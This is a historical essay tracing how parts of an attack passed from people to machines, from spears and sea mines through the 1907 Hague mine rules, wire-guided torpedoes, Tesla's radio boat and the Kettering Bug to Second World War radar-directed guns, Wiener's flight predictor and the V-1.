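# From direct control to remote drones to autonomous weapons: a history of delegating force to machines

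## The steps of an attack and who performs them

Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets that no person has individually selected. A few have been in service for decades, and since 2014 governments have argued over them under a United Nations weapons treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. People once found, chose and struck their targets by hand and eye. Over about 150 years, engineers moved parts of that job into mechanical triggers, gyroscopes (spinning wheels that hold a direction), homing devices, computers and, lately, artificial intelligence, and autonomous weapons are the latest result.

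Torpedoes were homing on ships and submarines by 1943, and sea mines had been sinking ships with nobody at the trigger long before that. Missile-firing drones became common only in this century. The usual three-stage history, in which soldiers held their weapons, then crews flew drones from far away, and now machines have begun to attack without them, does not match these dates. It works better to divide an attack into steps and ask, for each weapon, who or what performed each step.

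### Spear, bow and rifle

Soldiers with spears perform nearly every step of an attack themselves. They find an enemy, confirm that it is one, choose a target from those within reach, aim and throw. Once they have thrown the spear, they cannot change its course. A bow or a rifle adds distance, but the soldier still performs the same steps and cannot redirect the arrow or bullet either.

An attack of this kind has six steps. Someone or something must find a target, identify it (for example, as an enemy soldier rather than a farmer), choose it over anything else in view, release the weapon, steer the weapon toward the target, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be the wrong one. For a rifle, release includes aiming and pulling the trigger. Under direct control, a person in physical contact with the weapon performs the first four steps, and nobody performs the last two.

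That gap at the end is old. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a paper for the Washington think tank CNAS, point out that people have fought with projectiles they could not recall since the sling and stone. Only guided weapons with a communications link, a recent invention, let people redirect or abort a shot in flight. Crews have also attacked places they could not see since at least the catapult. So the hand weapon is a poor model of perfect human control, although people sometimes treat it as one in arguments about machines.

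In the online science magazine Undark, a review of Scharre's later book *Army of None* dates the first automation in war to the Gatling gun of the American Civil War. The gun mechanised loading and repeated firing, but a gunner still found the enemy, pointed the barrels and decided when to start firing, so none of the six steps passed to the machine.

Officers and engineers divide the sequence into more than six steps. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), by Robert Work, US deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, gives its military names, the "detect-to-engage" sequence or "kill chain". Scharre and Horowitz separate out tracking, ranking the targets, timing the shot and detonation, among other tasks. In practice, the boundaries between the six steps are unclear. When a fighter pilot fires at an aircraft too far away to see,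 for example, a computer has already done much of the identifying. It labels the contact, working mostly from radar, and the pilot has no image of the aircraft. The pilot weighs that label against the aircraft's height and speed, any signal identifying it as a friend, and the general situation, and then decides whether to fire.

Handing a step of an attack to a machine can increase a person's control over the result, and steering is the clearest example. By Work's figures, half of the American bombs dropped over Germany in the Second World War fell more than 3,300 feet from their targets, and commanders sent up to 1,000 bombers at once to make a hit likely. Guided weapons now miss by tens of feet or less on average. Scharre and Horowitz conclude that guidance gave people more control over force. They are right about where a weapon explodes, but guidance does not help an attacker who has chosen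 the wrong building.

### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers call the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting a loop, and describe a person's role by their position relative to it. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person to approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the machine attacks without waiting for approval, but a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the machine attacks and nobody can intervene.

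The middle arrangement gives people less control than it seems to. Armies and navies use it mainly against incoming missiles and rockets, which leave no time to approve each shot. Scharre and Horowitz concede that the people supervising such a system may be too slow to prevent a wrong engagement, though they can shut the system down before the next one.

Experts use "in the loop" to mean different things, so two people can agree on every fact about a missile and still disagree about whether it has a human in the loop. Scharre and Horowitz say an ordinary homing missile does, because a person decided on the target before launch, even if nobody can recall the missile afterwards. Work, by contrast, uses the phrase for a machine that performs one task and then waits for a person before starting the next. By that definition, the human is no longer in the loop after launch.

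A person's place in the loop can also depend on orders and settings. The US company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an "operator on the loop", according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul, They Need an Update*, but in a 2023 interview the company's chief executive described an operator who makes the final call on each attack. The same aircraft could fly under either rule. The loop terms are also not a legal requirement, at least in the United States. Horowitz (2025) complains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that officials and world leaders keep citing a Pentagon rule requiring a human in the loop, and that no such rule exists.

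### Who chose the target, and when

For a history, it is more useful to classify weapons by who performs the third step, choosing. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which sets American policy, defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one meant to attack only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version had "human operator", as Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed, but the deletion changes little because the newer glossary defines an operator as a person.

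Work distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons by when the target is chosen. A person chooses the target before activating a semi-autonomous weapon, while an autonomous weapon chooses its own target after a person activates it.

Scharre and Horowitz's figures for two anti-radar weapons illustrate the difference. The American HARM missile has a range of 90 kilometres and flies at over 1,200 kilometres an hour, so it stays in the air for about four and a half minutes. A crew that fired it with no particular radar in mind would almost certainly waste it. The Israeli Harpy has a range of 500 kilometres and a top speed of 185 kilometres an hour. It can circle over an area for at least 2.7 hours until a radar that meets its criteria switches on, and then dive into it. Weapons of this type are called loitering munitions. Their sensors need not be more sophisticated than those in homing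 missiles. Because the Harpy can stay in the air so long, its crew can launch it without knowing which radar it will destroy or where that radar is.

Some cases fall awkwardly between the two, most of them because of the phrase "specific target group". The directive's examples are a particular flight of aircraft or a particular formation of tanks. A general class of target, such as one model of tank, does not qualify. The CBU-105, an American bomb, releases 40 submunitions over a group of vehicles, and each one uses its own laser and infrared sensors to pick out a vehicle and attack it. Nobody decides which submunition attacks which vehicle, yet the Pentagon classes the bomb as semi-autonomous because a person chose the group. That seems reasonable when the whole attack takes seconds. Just Security describes a harder case, in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation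 that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the swarm searches for them one by one, it is hard to say whether anyone chose those targets, and the directive does not settle the question.

Scharre and Horowitz propose a definition that emphasizes people. They define an autonomous weapon as one meant to find its own targets and attack them when no person has decided that those particular targets should be hit. They avoid using the word "decision" for anything the weapon does, which keeps questions of machine intelligence and free will out of the definition.

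### A scale from the 1980s

A generation earlier, a writer named Roth had arranged computerised weapons along a continuum in the fall 1987 newsletter of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, an American campaign group. This account is second-hand, from a Stanford student website, *History & Development of Autonomous Weapons*.

The continuum starts with direct operator control, in which the operator is in some physical contact with the machine. The second level is teleoperator control, in which a person controls the machine from a distance. Science for the People's *Toys Against the People (Or Remote Warfare)*, an early account, describes how this works for an aircraft. A television camera on board sends pictures to a screen in front of a pilot on the ground, who sends steering signals back. Without a cable between them, the signal reaches only as far as the line of sight. Under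 preprogrammed operation, the third level, the machine follows a fixed set of orders by itself. Under structured control, the level before autonomy, it also has cameras or other sensors and responds in a rudimentary way to its surroundings.

Each level is clear on its own, but the levels have held up less well as a single scale. *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002), a National Academies committee report, instead used four classes, running from teleoperated through semiautonomous to two kinds of autonomous vehicle, one centred on the single platform and the other on a network. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, abandoned levels altogether. Scharre and Horowitz think levels work poorly because "autonomy" covers three separate things: how much say a person has while the machine runs, how complex the machine is, and which task it performs.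 A land mine and a toaster are alike in human control and complexity, since both run on a simple switch without anyone involved, so only the task explains why people worry about mines.

The table lays the six steps side by side to make their point easier to see. The drone in the table carries a laser-guided missile, which flies toward a spot of laser light that the crew shines on the target. The defensive gun, like the American Phalanx, shoots down missiles flying at a ship. In the table, it is in automatic mode with a person supervising.

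| Step | Rifle | Contact mine | Remotely piloted drone | Automatic defensive gun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Shooter | Nobody; the victim runs into it | Crew, by camera | Radar |
| Identify | Shooter | Nobody | Crew | Computer, by preset rules |
| Choose | Shooter | Nobody; a person chose only the place | Crew | Computer |
| Release | Shooter | Mechanical trigger | Crew, over the link | Computer |
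| Steer | Nobody | Nobody; the mine does not chase | Missile, toward the crew's laser spot | Nobody, once the shells leave the barrel |
| Call off | Nobody | Nobody | Crew, by moving the spot in time | Supervisor can stop the gun but not the shells |

The rifle and drone columns are almost the same, because the move from direct to remote control changed people's location far more than their decisions. People perform the first four steps in both cases, although a drone crew may be a continent away. One difference is that the crew has some chance of calling off the missile after firing, while a rifle shooter can't call back a bullet.

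The mine has the fewest people in its column and by far the simplest machinery. Roth's scale covers computerised weapons, so the mine doesn't strictly belong on it, but its single crude sensor would put it at structured control, two levels above the drone. Yet navies were laying contact mines decades before anyone flew an aircraft by radio. The gun doesn't fit the historical order from drones to autonomous weapons either, because the US Army and Navy brought in air defence systems with automatic modes in the 1980s, roughly twenty years before armed drones became a regular weapon. The gun's computer finds the target and fires, which a submarine crew does when using a homing torpedo. The torpedo then steers itself, while the gun's shells are unguided.

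### Where the history begins

There is no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, and the proposed definitions place the start of this history more than a century apart.

The students who reported Roth's scale counted a weapon as autonomous if it could identify a threat, decide whether to fire, and then aim, fire and reload on its own. Taken literally, the reloading requirement excludes any weapon that destroys itself in the attack, such as the Harpy. Sauer (2016), in *Stopping Killer Robots*, defines autonomy by the surroundings a weapon can handle. On this view the Phalanx is merely automatic, because it repeats preprogrammed actions against objects, within tight limits and in a fairly controlled setting. An autonomous weapon would operate without supervision in open and changing surroundings, and in 2016 such weapons were still mostly in the future. This definition is a sensible way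 to single out what worries campaigners, but it depends on a boundary between "automatic" and "autonomous" that, as Scharre and Horowitz say, nobody has drawn clearly.

Some critics use a wider definition, arguing that a homing weapon "selects" a target whenever its sensor locks on to one. Scharre and Horowitz answer that autonomous weapons would then date back to about the Second World War, and the debate would be "a lot of fuss for nothing". They start from the premise that such weapons, with a few exceptions, did not yet exist, and they reject definitions that include large numbers of weapons already in use. That is reasonable for diplomats who want to regulate something new, but a historian who does the same comes close to assuming that autonomous weapons are new.

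The Pentagon's definition falls in between. Under it, the first American autonomous weapons date from around 1980, by Work's account, though that date depends partly on the directive's exclusion of mines. In 1979 the US Navy fielded CAPTOR, a mine anchored in deep water that listened for submarines and released a homing torpedo at any it classed as hostile. Work grants that CAPTOR had the attributes of an autonomous weapon, but because of the exclusion it is not officially one. If mines counted and "select" were read generously, the first autonomous weapons would be the sea mines of the nineteenth century.

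## Mines, guided torpedoes and pilotless aircraft before 1939

### Weapons that the victim sets off

To lay a tripwire mine, a soldier stretches a wire across a path and ties it to the pin of a hidden explosive charge. Whoever walks into the wire pulls out the pin, which releases a spring-loaded striker that hits a cap and fires the charge. In a pressure mine, the weight of a foot or a wheel sets off the charge instead. A farmer or a cow will trigger a mine as surely as an infantryman. The soldier chooses where to lay it, but nobody chooses the victim or the moment, and the soldier may be a hundred miles away when it goes off.

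A naval contact mine floats below the surface, tied by a cable to a weight on the seabed. An early German model, the C 77, carried 40 kilograms of explosive and five detonators under lead caps, according to marineforum's *Mine warfare in the North Sea*. In mines of this type, a passing hull bends one of the soft caps and breaks a glass tube of acid inside it. The acid runs into a small battery, and the current fires the charge. Letts (2017) explains in *Naval mines* that people in the nineteenth century called such mines "torpedoes". The torpedoes that Admiral Farragut famously damned in the American Civil War were therefore stationary mines.

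Navies also had mines that were fired by a person. Higgins, in *The Hague Peace Conferences and Other International Conferences* (1909), describes observation mines, which lay along a coast with wires running back to land. A watcher waited for an enemy ship to come close, then fired the mine electrically. Because the watcher identified and chose the target, he could let a merchant vessel pass. But such a mine needed a cable and a lookout, so it worked only near a friendly shore, whereas automatic mines were cheap and worked anywhere.

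A moored mine could also break loose and drift. Russia and Japan planted some 3,000 to 5,000 mines around Port Arthur, a Russian base on the Chinese coast, during their war of 1904–05. A US Navy memorandum, sent with the US State Department's *The Secretary of State to the French Chargé d'Affaires* (1906), explains that the mooring chains rusted or wore through, especially in winter storms. If a chain broke near the top, the mine floated to the surface, where a lookout might see it in calm weather. If it broke near the seabed, the weight of the trailing chain held the mine just under the surface, out of sight.

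The memorandum lists 19 ships that drifting mines destroyed off China between 1904 and 1906, including Chinese, Japanese, British, German and American vessels. In September 1905 an American squadron steamed past the Shantung Promontory. An hour later a merchant steamer on the same course hit a mine and sank in ten minutes, killing 16 people. In 1907 the Chinese delegation at The Hague put the number of Chinese dead at 500 to 600, most of whom died without the outside world hearing of it.

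### Objections from the crossbow to the mine

Truman Newberry, the acting navy secretary who signed the American covering letter, wrote that new weapons draw criticism on humanitarian grounds "in their infancy" but are eventually accepted unless they are treacherous or cause needless suffering.

The history of the crossbow supports Newberry's view. In 1139 the Second Lateran Council, an assembly of the Catholic Church, threatened crossbowmen and archers with excommunication if they practised their "deadly" art against Christians. The canon covers ordinary bows as well as crossbows and doesn't mention distance, though writers on drones and robots often cite it as the first protest against killing from a distance. The usual explanation for the ban, that a crossbow let a commoner with little training kill an armoured knight, is a later inference.

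Hardly anyone obeyed the ban. Richard I of England employed crossbowmen and died of a crossbow wound in 1199. In Magna Carta, in 1215, King John promised to expel foreign crossbowmen from England, but this was because they were his mercenaries, not because of the ban. At Crécy in 1346, Genoese crossbowmen shot at English archers, who were fellow Christians.

Land mines caused a similar quarrel among soldiers. In 1862 the Confederate general Gabriel Rains buried shells with pressure-sensitive fuses in the path of Union troops in Virginia. James Longstreet, a fellow Confederate general, told him to stop. The Confederate war secretary then ruled that troops could bury shells to defend a position or slow a pursuit, but not merely to kill a few of the enemy. Two years later, in Georgia, the Union general William Sherman came upon an officer whose foot had been blown to pieces by a buried shell.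 Sherman called this "not war, but murder" and made Confederate prisoners march ahead to dig up the remaining shells or set them off.

Drifting sea mines drew a different objection, that they killed people who had no part in the war and no way to avoid them. T. E. Holland, an Oxford authority on naval law, argued in a letter of May 1904 (reproduced by Project Gutenberg) that a neutral captain can steer clear of a battle because it is visible. He wrote that no custom of war allowed a navy to make the open sea dangerous in secret. Newberry also accepted this, despite the general remark about new weapons, and wanted a treaty. The State Department added in its letter that it was no use holding a country responsible for the damage its mines did, because nobody could tell whose mine had sunk a particular ship.

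### The Hague rules of 1907

Delegates from 44 states discussed automatic contact mines at the Second Hague Peace Conference in 1907. Their treaty, reprinted by the US State Department, does not outlaw the mines. Its preamble acknowledges that a ban was impossible at the time.

Article 1 sets three technical rules. An unanchored mine must become harmless "one hour at most" after the person who laid it ceases to control it, an anchored mine as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo once it has missed. These rules limit how long a weapon may stay dangerous without a person in control, but not what it hits in that time, so an unanchored mine could destroy a fishing boat within the hour without violating Article 1.

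The one-hour limit was a compromise. Britain had proposed banning unanchored mines. Italy wanted a weak ship to be able to drop them in its wake to try to escape a stronger one, and suggested the time limit. Japan made a similar proposal, and Britain accepted it. Newberry had already warned against any "limited time" because navies would argue over its length, and thought a floating mine should last no longer than a torpedo's run. The German admiral Siegel complained that mines limited to one hour would be useless to a fleeing fleet.

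The other articles required "every possible precaution" for peaceful shipping when a navy used anchored mines, told each country to remove its own mines after the war, and prohibited mining an enemy's coast with the "sole object" of stopping merchant ships. What the treaty left out was any limit on where a navy could lay anchored mines. Several stricter proposals had more supporters than opponents, but the committee decided to keep only what an absolute majority had backed, and so many delegations abstained or stayed away that the proposals fell. Higgins recorded the votes:

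| Proposal | For | Against | Abstained | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban floating mines for five years (Germany) | 15 | 9 | 14 | 6 |
| Keep anchored mines inside territorial waters | 15 | 11 | 10 | 8 |
| Allow anchored mines only to defend one's own coast (Colombia) | 16 | 15 | 6 | 7 |
| Set deadlines for replacing unsafe mines (Britain) | 17 | 9 | 10 | 8 |

The lack of a deadline weakened Article 1 the most. Article 6 required countries whose mines did not meet the new standard only to convert them "as soon as possible", which Higgins thought in effect cancelled the technical rules. The ban on laying mines against trade was nearly as weak, because a navy could always claim a second purpose. Germany's delegate made much the same point, and both Germany and France refused to accept the ban. Under Article 7, the treaty applied only if every country in a war had joined it.

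The Colombian delegate, Triana, pleaded for mines to be used only for defence. He pitied brave men killed by a device whose owner was absent, and called the drifting mine "the hatred of man extended like a curse" over the sea. Ernest Satow, for Britain, argued that neutrals' right to sail the high seas safely should come first because it was permanent, while a belligerent used those waters only temporarily, for a battle. The German delegate, Baron Marschall von Bieberstein, replied that sailors' conscience and good sense would be the best protection, and that rules no navy could keep in an emergency would bring the law into contempt.

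Marschall had a point about unworkable rules, but a sailor's conscience could affect only the laying of a mine and could not protect a ship that struck it three months later. Britain's position was partly self-interested too. Letts cites legal scholars who think Britain wanted mines kept out of the open sea to preserve its naval dominance. Captain Castiglia, Italy's naval delegate, had praised mines as a cheap defence for countries with weak navies.

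The treaty took effect in 1910, four years before the First World War. Russia had never joined, as Plotnikov (2025) notes in *International Law on Naval Mines*, so under Article 7 the rules did not strictly bind anyone once Russia was fighting. Within days of the war's start, the Admiralty accused the Germans of scattering contact mines over the open North Sea. In its warning, found in *papers relating to maritime danger zones*, it described four large merchant ships passing within a mile of the minefield that had sunk the cruiser HMS Amphion. It also claimed the liberty to do the same in self-defence. The text of the Convention gave little basis for a complaint, and a minister, Lord Wimborne, told the House of Lords that the German mining was out of harmony with its "spirit", according to a newspaper report in Papers Past's *Mines and Humanity*.

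Britain and Germany each accused the other of starting the mining of the North Sea. A German officer, Captain Hollweg, said that Britain had laid the first minefield in the middle of it. Thomas Macnamara, answering for the Admiralty in Hansard for 14 December 1916, called this "notoriously false" and said that Britain, unlike Germany, had announced its danger area at once. Both were wartime statements by interested parties. By marineforum's count, Britain had laid 95,899 mines in the North Sea by the armistice.

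The delegates had promised to reopen the subject within seven years, but a third peace conference never met. Their treaty is still the only one specifically about sea mines. Arimatsu pointed out in a 2014 workshop summary for Chatham House that sea mines remain lawful, even though most states have given up anti-personnel land mines. Plotnikov argues that the old duty to clear mines after a war could extend to anchored sea drones that use AI to recognise and attack enemy warships.

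### Torpedoes on wires and Tesla's boat

The self-propelled torpedo that Robert Whitehead developed in the 1860s kept its depth with a pendulum and a valve that reacted to water pressure. In the 1890s engineers added a gyroscope, which sensed any turn away from the launch heading and moved the rudder to correct it. The torpedo was preprogrammed, and the crew could not control it after launch.

A wire allowed an operator to steer a torpedo after launch. *Improvement in electro-magnetic steering apparatus for submarine torpedo-boats* (1877), a US patent applied for in 1872, describes how an operator on shore sends current from a battery through an insulated telegraph cable to work the boat's steering gear. John Lay, an American, built and sold torpedoes of this kind in the 1870s, but they were unreliable. In 1879 the Peruvian warship *Huáscar* launched one at a Chilean ship off Antofagasta,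 and it turned round and headed back. A Peruvian officer jumped into the sea to push it off course.

In 1877 Louis Brennan patented a torpedo that used wire for power as well as steering. It held two drums of thin steel wire, each geared to a propeller. A steam winch on the shore hauled the wire off the drums, which spun the propellers and drove the torpedo away from the winch. The operator turned the rudder by pulling one wire faster than the other, and tracked the torpedo by a small mast that stuck out of the water. Britain bought the invention for its harbour forts and kept it in service until 1906, but never fired it in war.

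The Brennan crew performed all six steps of an attack, including the last two, which a rifle shooter cannot perform. They could steer the torpedo throughout its run and turn it away from a ship they had misidentified. A remotely controlled weapon, with a person making every choice, was therefore in service well before the First World War. Its wire tied it to a fort and limited its range to a mile or so.

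In 1898, the electrical inventor Nikola Tesla showed a radio-controlled steel boat about four feet long at an exhibition in Madison Square Garden, according to PBS's *A Revolutionary Demonstration*. He stressed in his patent, *Method of and apparatus for controlling mechanism of moving vessels or vehicles* (1898), that the boat needed no cable or other physical connection to the operator.

The receiver was a small cylinder of oxidised metal grains, which normally lay loose and carried almost no current. When the operator turned a handle on the control box, the box sent out an electrical pulse that made the grains conduct. This closed a circuit on the boat, and clockwork moved a switch on by a quarter turn. Clockwork also flipped the cylinder end over end to shake the grains loose for the next pulse. The switch's four positions followed a fixed order: rudder one way, stop, rudder the other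 way, stop. To turn left twice, the operator therefore had to step past right in between. Quick turns of the handle lit coloured lamps on the boat, which showed the operator where the rudder was.

Tesla listed peaceful uses such as carrying mail, exploring and killing whales, but expected the invention to be most valuable in war. *Nikola Tesla Patents*, on the Tesla Universe site, records his claim that it would tend to "bring about and maintain permanent peace among nations" because its destructiveness was "certain and unlimited". In an earlier draft, included in *Tesla patent drawings* on the same site, he reasoned that no armour could withstand the charge such a boat might carry. Presumably he thought that countries would not risk war if any of them could sink any ship.

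In 1917 the German navy tried using fast motorboats full of explosives off the Belgian coast. An operator on shore steered each boat through a long cable, while an aircraft overhead radioed directions. In October one of the boats hit and damaged the British warship HMS Erebus, which was back in service before the end of the year.

### The Kettering Bug

American engineers were meanwhile working on a weapon that needed no operator after launch. In 1917, Charles Kettering of Dayton, Ohio, designed the Kettering Aerial Torpedo, or "Bug", a small pilotless biplane whose flight was preprogrammed.

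Before launch, the crew pointed the track toward the target, measured the distance and the wind, worked out how many times the engine would have to turn to carry the Bug that far, and set a counter to that number. The Bug ran down the track on a four-wheeled dolly and took off. A gyroscope from the Sperry company sensed when the aircraft turned off its heading, and an aneroid barometer, a sealed metal capsule that swells as the air thins, sensed its height. Both acted on the controls through air pressure and vacuum. When the counter reached the set number, the engine stopped, the wings came off, and the body fell with 180 pounds of explosive in its nose.

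Published descriptions differ on how the Bug's engine was cut off. The National Museum of the US Air Force's *Kettering Aerial Torpedo “Bug”* describes a control that shut off the engine after a set length of time, while Dayton Daily News' *The Bug, one of the world's first drones, built in Dayton* describes a mechanical counter that tracked the distance. Neither method could measure the Bug's position, so an unexpected headwind would bring it down short. Over the planned range of about 75 miles, a one-degree heading error would put it 1.3 miles to one side. A crew could reasonably aim it at little other than a town, and could not call it back.

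The Bug failed most of its tests. MiGFlug's *America Built a Cruise Missile in 1918* cites the historian Kenneth Werrell's count of seven successes in 24 attempts: two of six at Dayton, one of four at Amityville, and four of 14 at Carlstrom Field in Florida. The first test flight, on 14 September 1918, covered about a hundred feet. On 4 October the cut-off failed and the Bug kept flying until it ran out of petrol.

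The Dayton-Wright company had built 45 Bugs by the armistice, and none saw combat. The Army spent about $275,000 on the project over three years. In 1920 it moved on to full-sized aircraft with better Sperry gyroscopes, and test flights from Mitchel Field in New York the next summer covered reasonable distances with mixed accuracy, according to Hill Air Force Base's *Science at War*. Money ran short in the 1920s. Like the Bug, the German V-1 flying bomb of 1944 used a gyroscope for heading, a barometer for height and a counter for distance.

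### Target aircraft and teletanks

Radio control of full-sized aircraft became routine between the wars, mostly for gunnery practice. Britain's Queen Bee of 1935 was a version of the Tiger Moth training biplane. An operator on the ground or on a ship sent it commands with a dial like a telephone's, and naval gunners could fire at it without putting a pilot at risk. Britain built about 400. The US Navy soon had its own radio-controlled targets, which were the first aircraft to be called "drones" in numbers. By most accounts, the name was a nod to the Queen Bee.

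In the 1930s Soviet engineers fitted light tanks with radio receivers and armed them with machine guns and flamethrowers. A crew followed several hundred metres behind in a second tank and sent coded signals to make the first drive, turn or fire. The Red Army used these "teletanks" against Finland in the winter of 1939–40, with modest results. The teletanks had no television cameras, so the crew had to find and identify targets from inside their own tank, looking past the one they controlled.

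## The Second World War: computers that aimed guns and weapons that homed

A gunner who aims straight at a distant aircraft will miss it, because the aircraft moves while the shell is in flight. If a shell takes ten seconds to reach the aircraft's height, an aircraft flying at 180 metres a second, about 400 miles an hour, covers 1,800 metres in that time. The gunner has to aim at the point where the aircraft will be when the shell arrives. Gunners call the distance from the aircraft to that point the lead. If they overestimate the aircraft's speed by 5 per cent, the shell arrives 90 metres too far ahead and probably does no damage.

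In the 1930s, crews of heavy guns used a mechanical computer called a director to work out how far ahead of an aircraft to aim. Several soldiers stood around it, followed the aircraft through telescopes and turned handwheels to keep pointers lined up. *Datum for its Own Annihilation* (Mindell, 1996), a history of control engineering, calls them "human servomechanisms". A servomechanism is a motor that keeps correcting its own position, and the soldiers did much the same job by hand. During the war, American engineers replaced many of these soldiers with servomechanisms.

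### From the radar to the shell

The most automatic Allied system combined a radar, the SCR-584, with an electrical director, the M9, and a motor-driven 90-millimetre gun. The radar crew sat in a darkened trailer and could search the sky out to 90,000 yards. Once an operator picked out an echo on the screen, the radar could follow that aircraft automatically. Its beam pointed slightly off-centre and spun round the centre line 30 times a second. The echo stayed steady as long as the aircraft was on the centre line. If the aircraft moved left, the echo grew stronger each time the beam swung left, and motors turned the antenna until the echo was steady again.

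The M9 came from Bell Laboratories, the telephone company's research arm, where the engineer David Parkinson thought of it in a dream, according to the Computer History Museum's *Ready. Aim. Fire*. It represented distances as voltages. From the radar's direction, elevation and range it worked out the aircraft's position along three axes, two horizontal and one vertical. The rate at which each voltage changed gave the speed along that axis, and the director then applied a simple rule:

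future position = present position + speed × the shell's time of flight

The calculation is difficult because the shell's time of flight depends on the aircraft's future position, which in turn depends on the time of flight. Suppose a shell needs ten seconds to reach the aircraft's current position. In ten seconds the aircraft will have flown 1,800 metres, and a shell needs eleven seconds to reach that new point. In eleven seconds the aircraft will have flown 1,980 metres, which changes the time of flight again. The M9 fed each new time back into the calculation until the result stopped changing, then sent the gun its direction and elevation.

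Small tracking errors cause large misses. If the radar places an aircraft five metres too far back and, one second later, five metres too far forward, the director overestimates its speed by 10 metres a second. A shell that takes 10 seconds to arrive then misses by 100 metres. Measuring the speed over 10 seconds instead of one cuts that miss to 10 metres, but the director is then slow to register a turn. Like the older mechanical directors, the M9 assumed that the aircraft would hold its course and height.

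The US Army ordered 200 of the new directors in November 1941, before anyone had finished testing the prototype. Tests showed it was about as good as the mechanical directors, or slightly worse. The Army wanted it anyway, because the firms that made precision gears could not keep up with demand and a telephone manufacturer had spare capacity. Bell engineers improved the design before production began.

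The last part of the system was the proximity fuze, which put a tiny radio transmitter and receiver inside the shell. Ordinary anti-aircraft shells had time fuzes, which the crew set before firing to burst after a given number of seconds, and a small timing error wasted the shell. With a proximity fuze, the reflected signal grew stronger as the shell neared an aircraft, and at a set strength the fuze detonated the charge. Mindell calls such a shell a "one-dimensional guided missile", though the fuze controlled only when the shell exploded and could not steer it. Some gun crews distrusted the new fuzes at first because accurate fire looked inaccurate. Time-fuzed shells had filled the sky around a target with bursts, whereas proximity shells that missed exploded far beyond it.

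People still decided which echo to follow, judged whether it was hostile, loaded the gun and decided when to open fire. They also took over tracking, using telescopes, when the radar picked up echoes from the ground or could not separate two aircraft flying close together. Of the six steps of an attack, the machine had taken over only the aiming, which is part of the release step, and the exact timing of the burst.

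Some engineers wanted more automation. In April 1945 Ivan Getting, a physicist at the Radiation Laboratory, the wartime radar centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote to the US Navy that human judgement introduced wrong guesses, that operators succumbed to "battle fever", and that people were too slow and could not use all the data. He was lobbying at the time for a more automatic system of his own. Mindell thinks much of the trouble arose because separate organisations had designed the radar and the director. For instance, the radar operators sat inside a trailer and the telescope operators outside, which made switching between them awkward.

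The fear that crews would crack under fire had some basis, but nobody could predict who would. Psychologists working for the American fire-control programme examined five British seamen, two of whom had broken down in combat off Crete. They could not tell which two, even after using inkblot tests, eye examinations and electric shocks.

### Wiener's attempt to predict the pilot

A pilot who knows that gunners assume a straight course has good reason to turn. In late 1940, Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, began working on the problem of aiming at turning aircraft for the National Defense Research Committee, which ran American weapons research. The engineer Julian Bigelow assisted him.

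Their first circuit predicted straight flight well but wildly overshot the new course when the aircraft turned. Making the circuit steadier also made it less accurate, so Wiener turned to statistics to find the best compromise, as he describes in his final report, *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control* (Wiener, 1942). An aircraft's path is partly regular and partly random. Bumpy air and small corrections push the aircraft about, but it cannot jump from one course to another, so its last few seconds of flight contain some information about the next few.

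Wiener measured how much with a quantity called autocorrelation. In outline, one takes a list of numbers recorded once a second, multiplies each number by the one recorded, say, five seconds later, and averages the products over the whole flight. A high average (compared with the result for no delay) means that the present is a good guide to what will happen five seconds from now. Repeating this for other delays shows how quickly the past stops being useful. From these averages Wiener calculated a set of weights, *w*, and used them to predict the aircraft's position 20 seconds ahead along each horizontal axis:

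prediction = *w*₀ × position now + *w*₁ × position 1 second ago + … + *w*₁₀ × position 10 seconds ago

He chose the weights that minimized the average squared error. He admitted that this did not quite match what a gunner needs. Squaring puts great emphasis on the worst predictions, but a shell that bursts 100 yards from an aircraft is as useless as one that bursts a mile away. He used squares because the mathematics was manageable.

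Bigelow built a laboratory test in which a spot of light moved across a wall and a person tried to follow it with a second spot, using a deliberately misleading control. The machine predicted the person's movements well enough that George Stibitz, who supervised the project, felt it was reading his mind. Warren Weaver, who ran the fire-control section, wondered whether this was "a useful miracle or a useless miracle".

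The Army gave Wiener records of two flights over Camp Davis in North Carolina, numbered 303 and 304, and he used them to compare his statistical method with a much simpler one. The simple rule doubled the aircraft's movement over the last ten seconds and added it to the present position. A prediction within 40 yards counted as a hit. On flight 303, which had supplied its weights, the statistical method scored 43 hits to the simple rule's 41. With the same weights on flight 304, it scored 48 to the simple rule's 53. In January 1943 Wiener tried a version based on data from both flights, which scored 72 hits overall to the simple rule's 77.

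Wiener concluded that the method was not worth building for heavy guns. He thought the main reason was that an aircraft had a considerable chance of changing its flight pattern during the 20 seconds a shell was in the air, and no calculation could remove that uncertainty. He would have needed records of dozens and probably hundreds of flights to design a proper predictor, which would have taken too long to help in that war. Mindell adds that the predictor required complicated electronics and, in theory, a very long record of each aircraft's past, but gunners had only seconds. The committee ended the project that month. Mindell finds this odd, since the contracts had cost little more than $30,000, and wonders whether Wiener's politics or dislike of secrecy played a part, but the hit counts are enough to explain the decision.

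### The V-1 as a weapon and as a target

In June 1944 Germany began launching V-1 flying bombs at London. The V-1 flew straight because it had no pilot. Like the Kettering Bug, it was preprogrammed, but it had a jet engine and a far larger charge of about 850 kilograms. A magnetic compass corrected its gyroscope's slow drift, and a small propeller on the nose ran a distance counter down. When the counter reached zero, the controls locked and the bomb dived.

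The V-1's launch crew could aim it only at something the size of a city. Most V-1s carried no transmitter, so the Germans relied partly on agents in Britain to tell them where the bombs had landed. Those agents were working for British intelligence, which had them send misleading reports.

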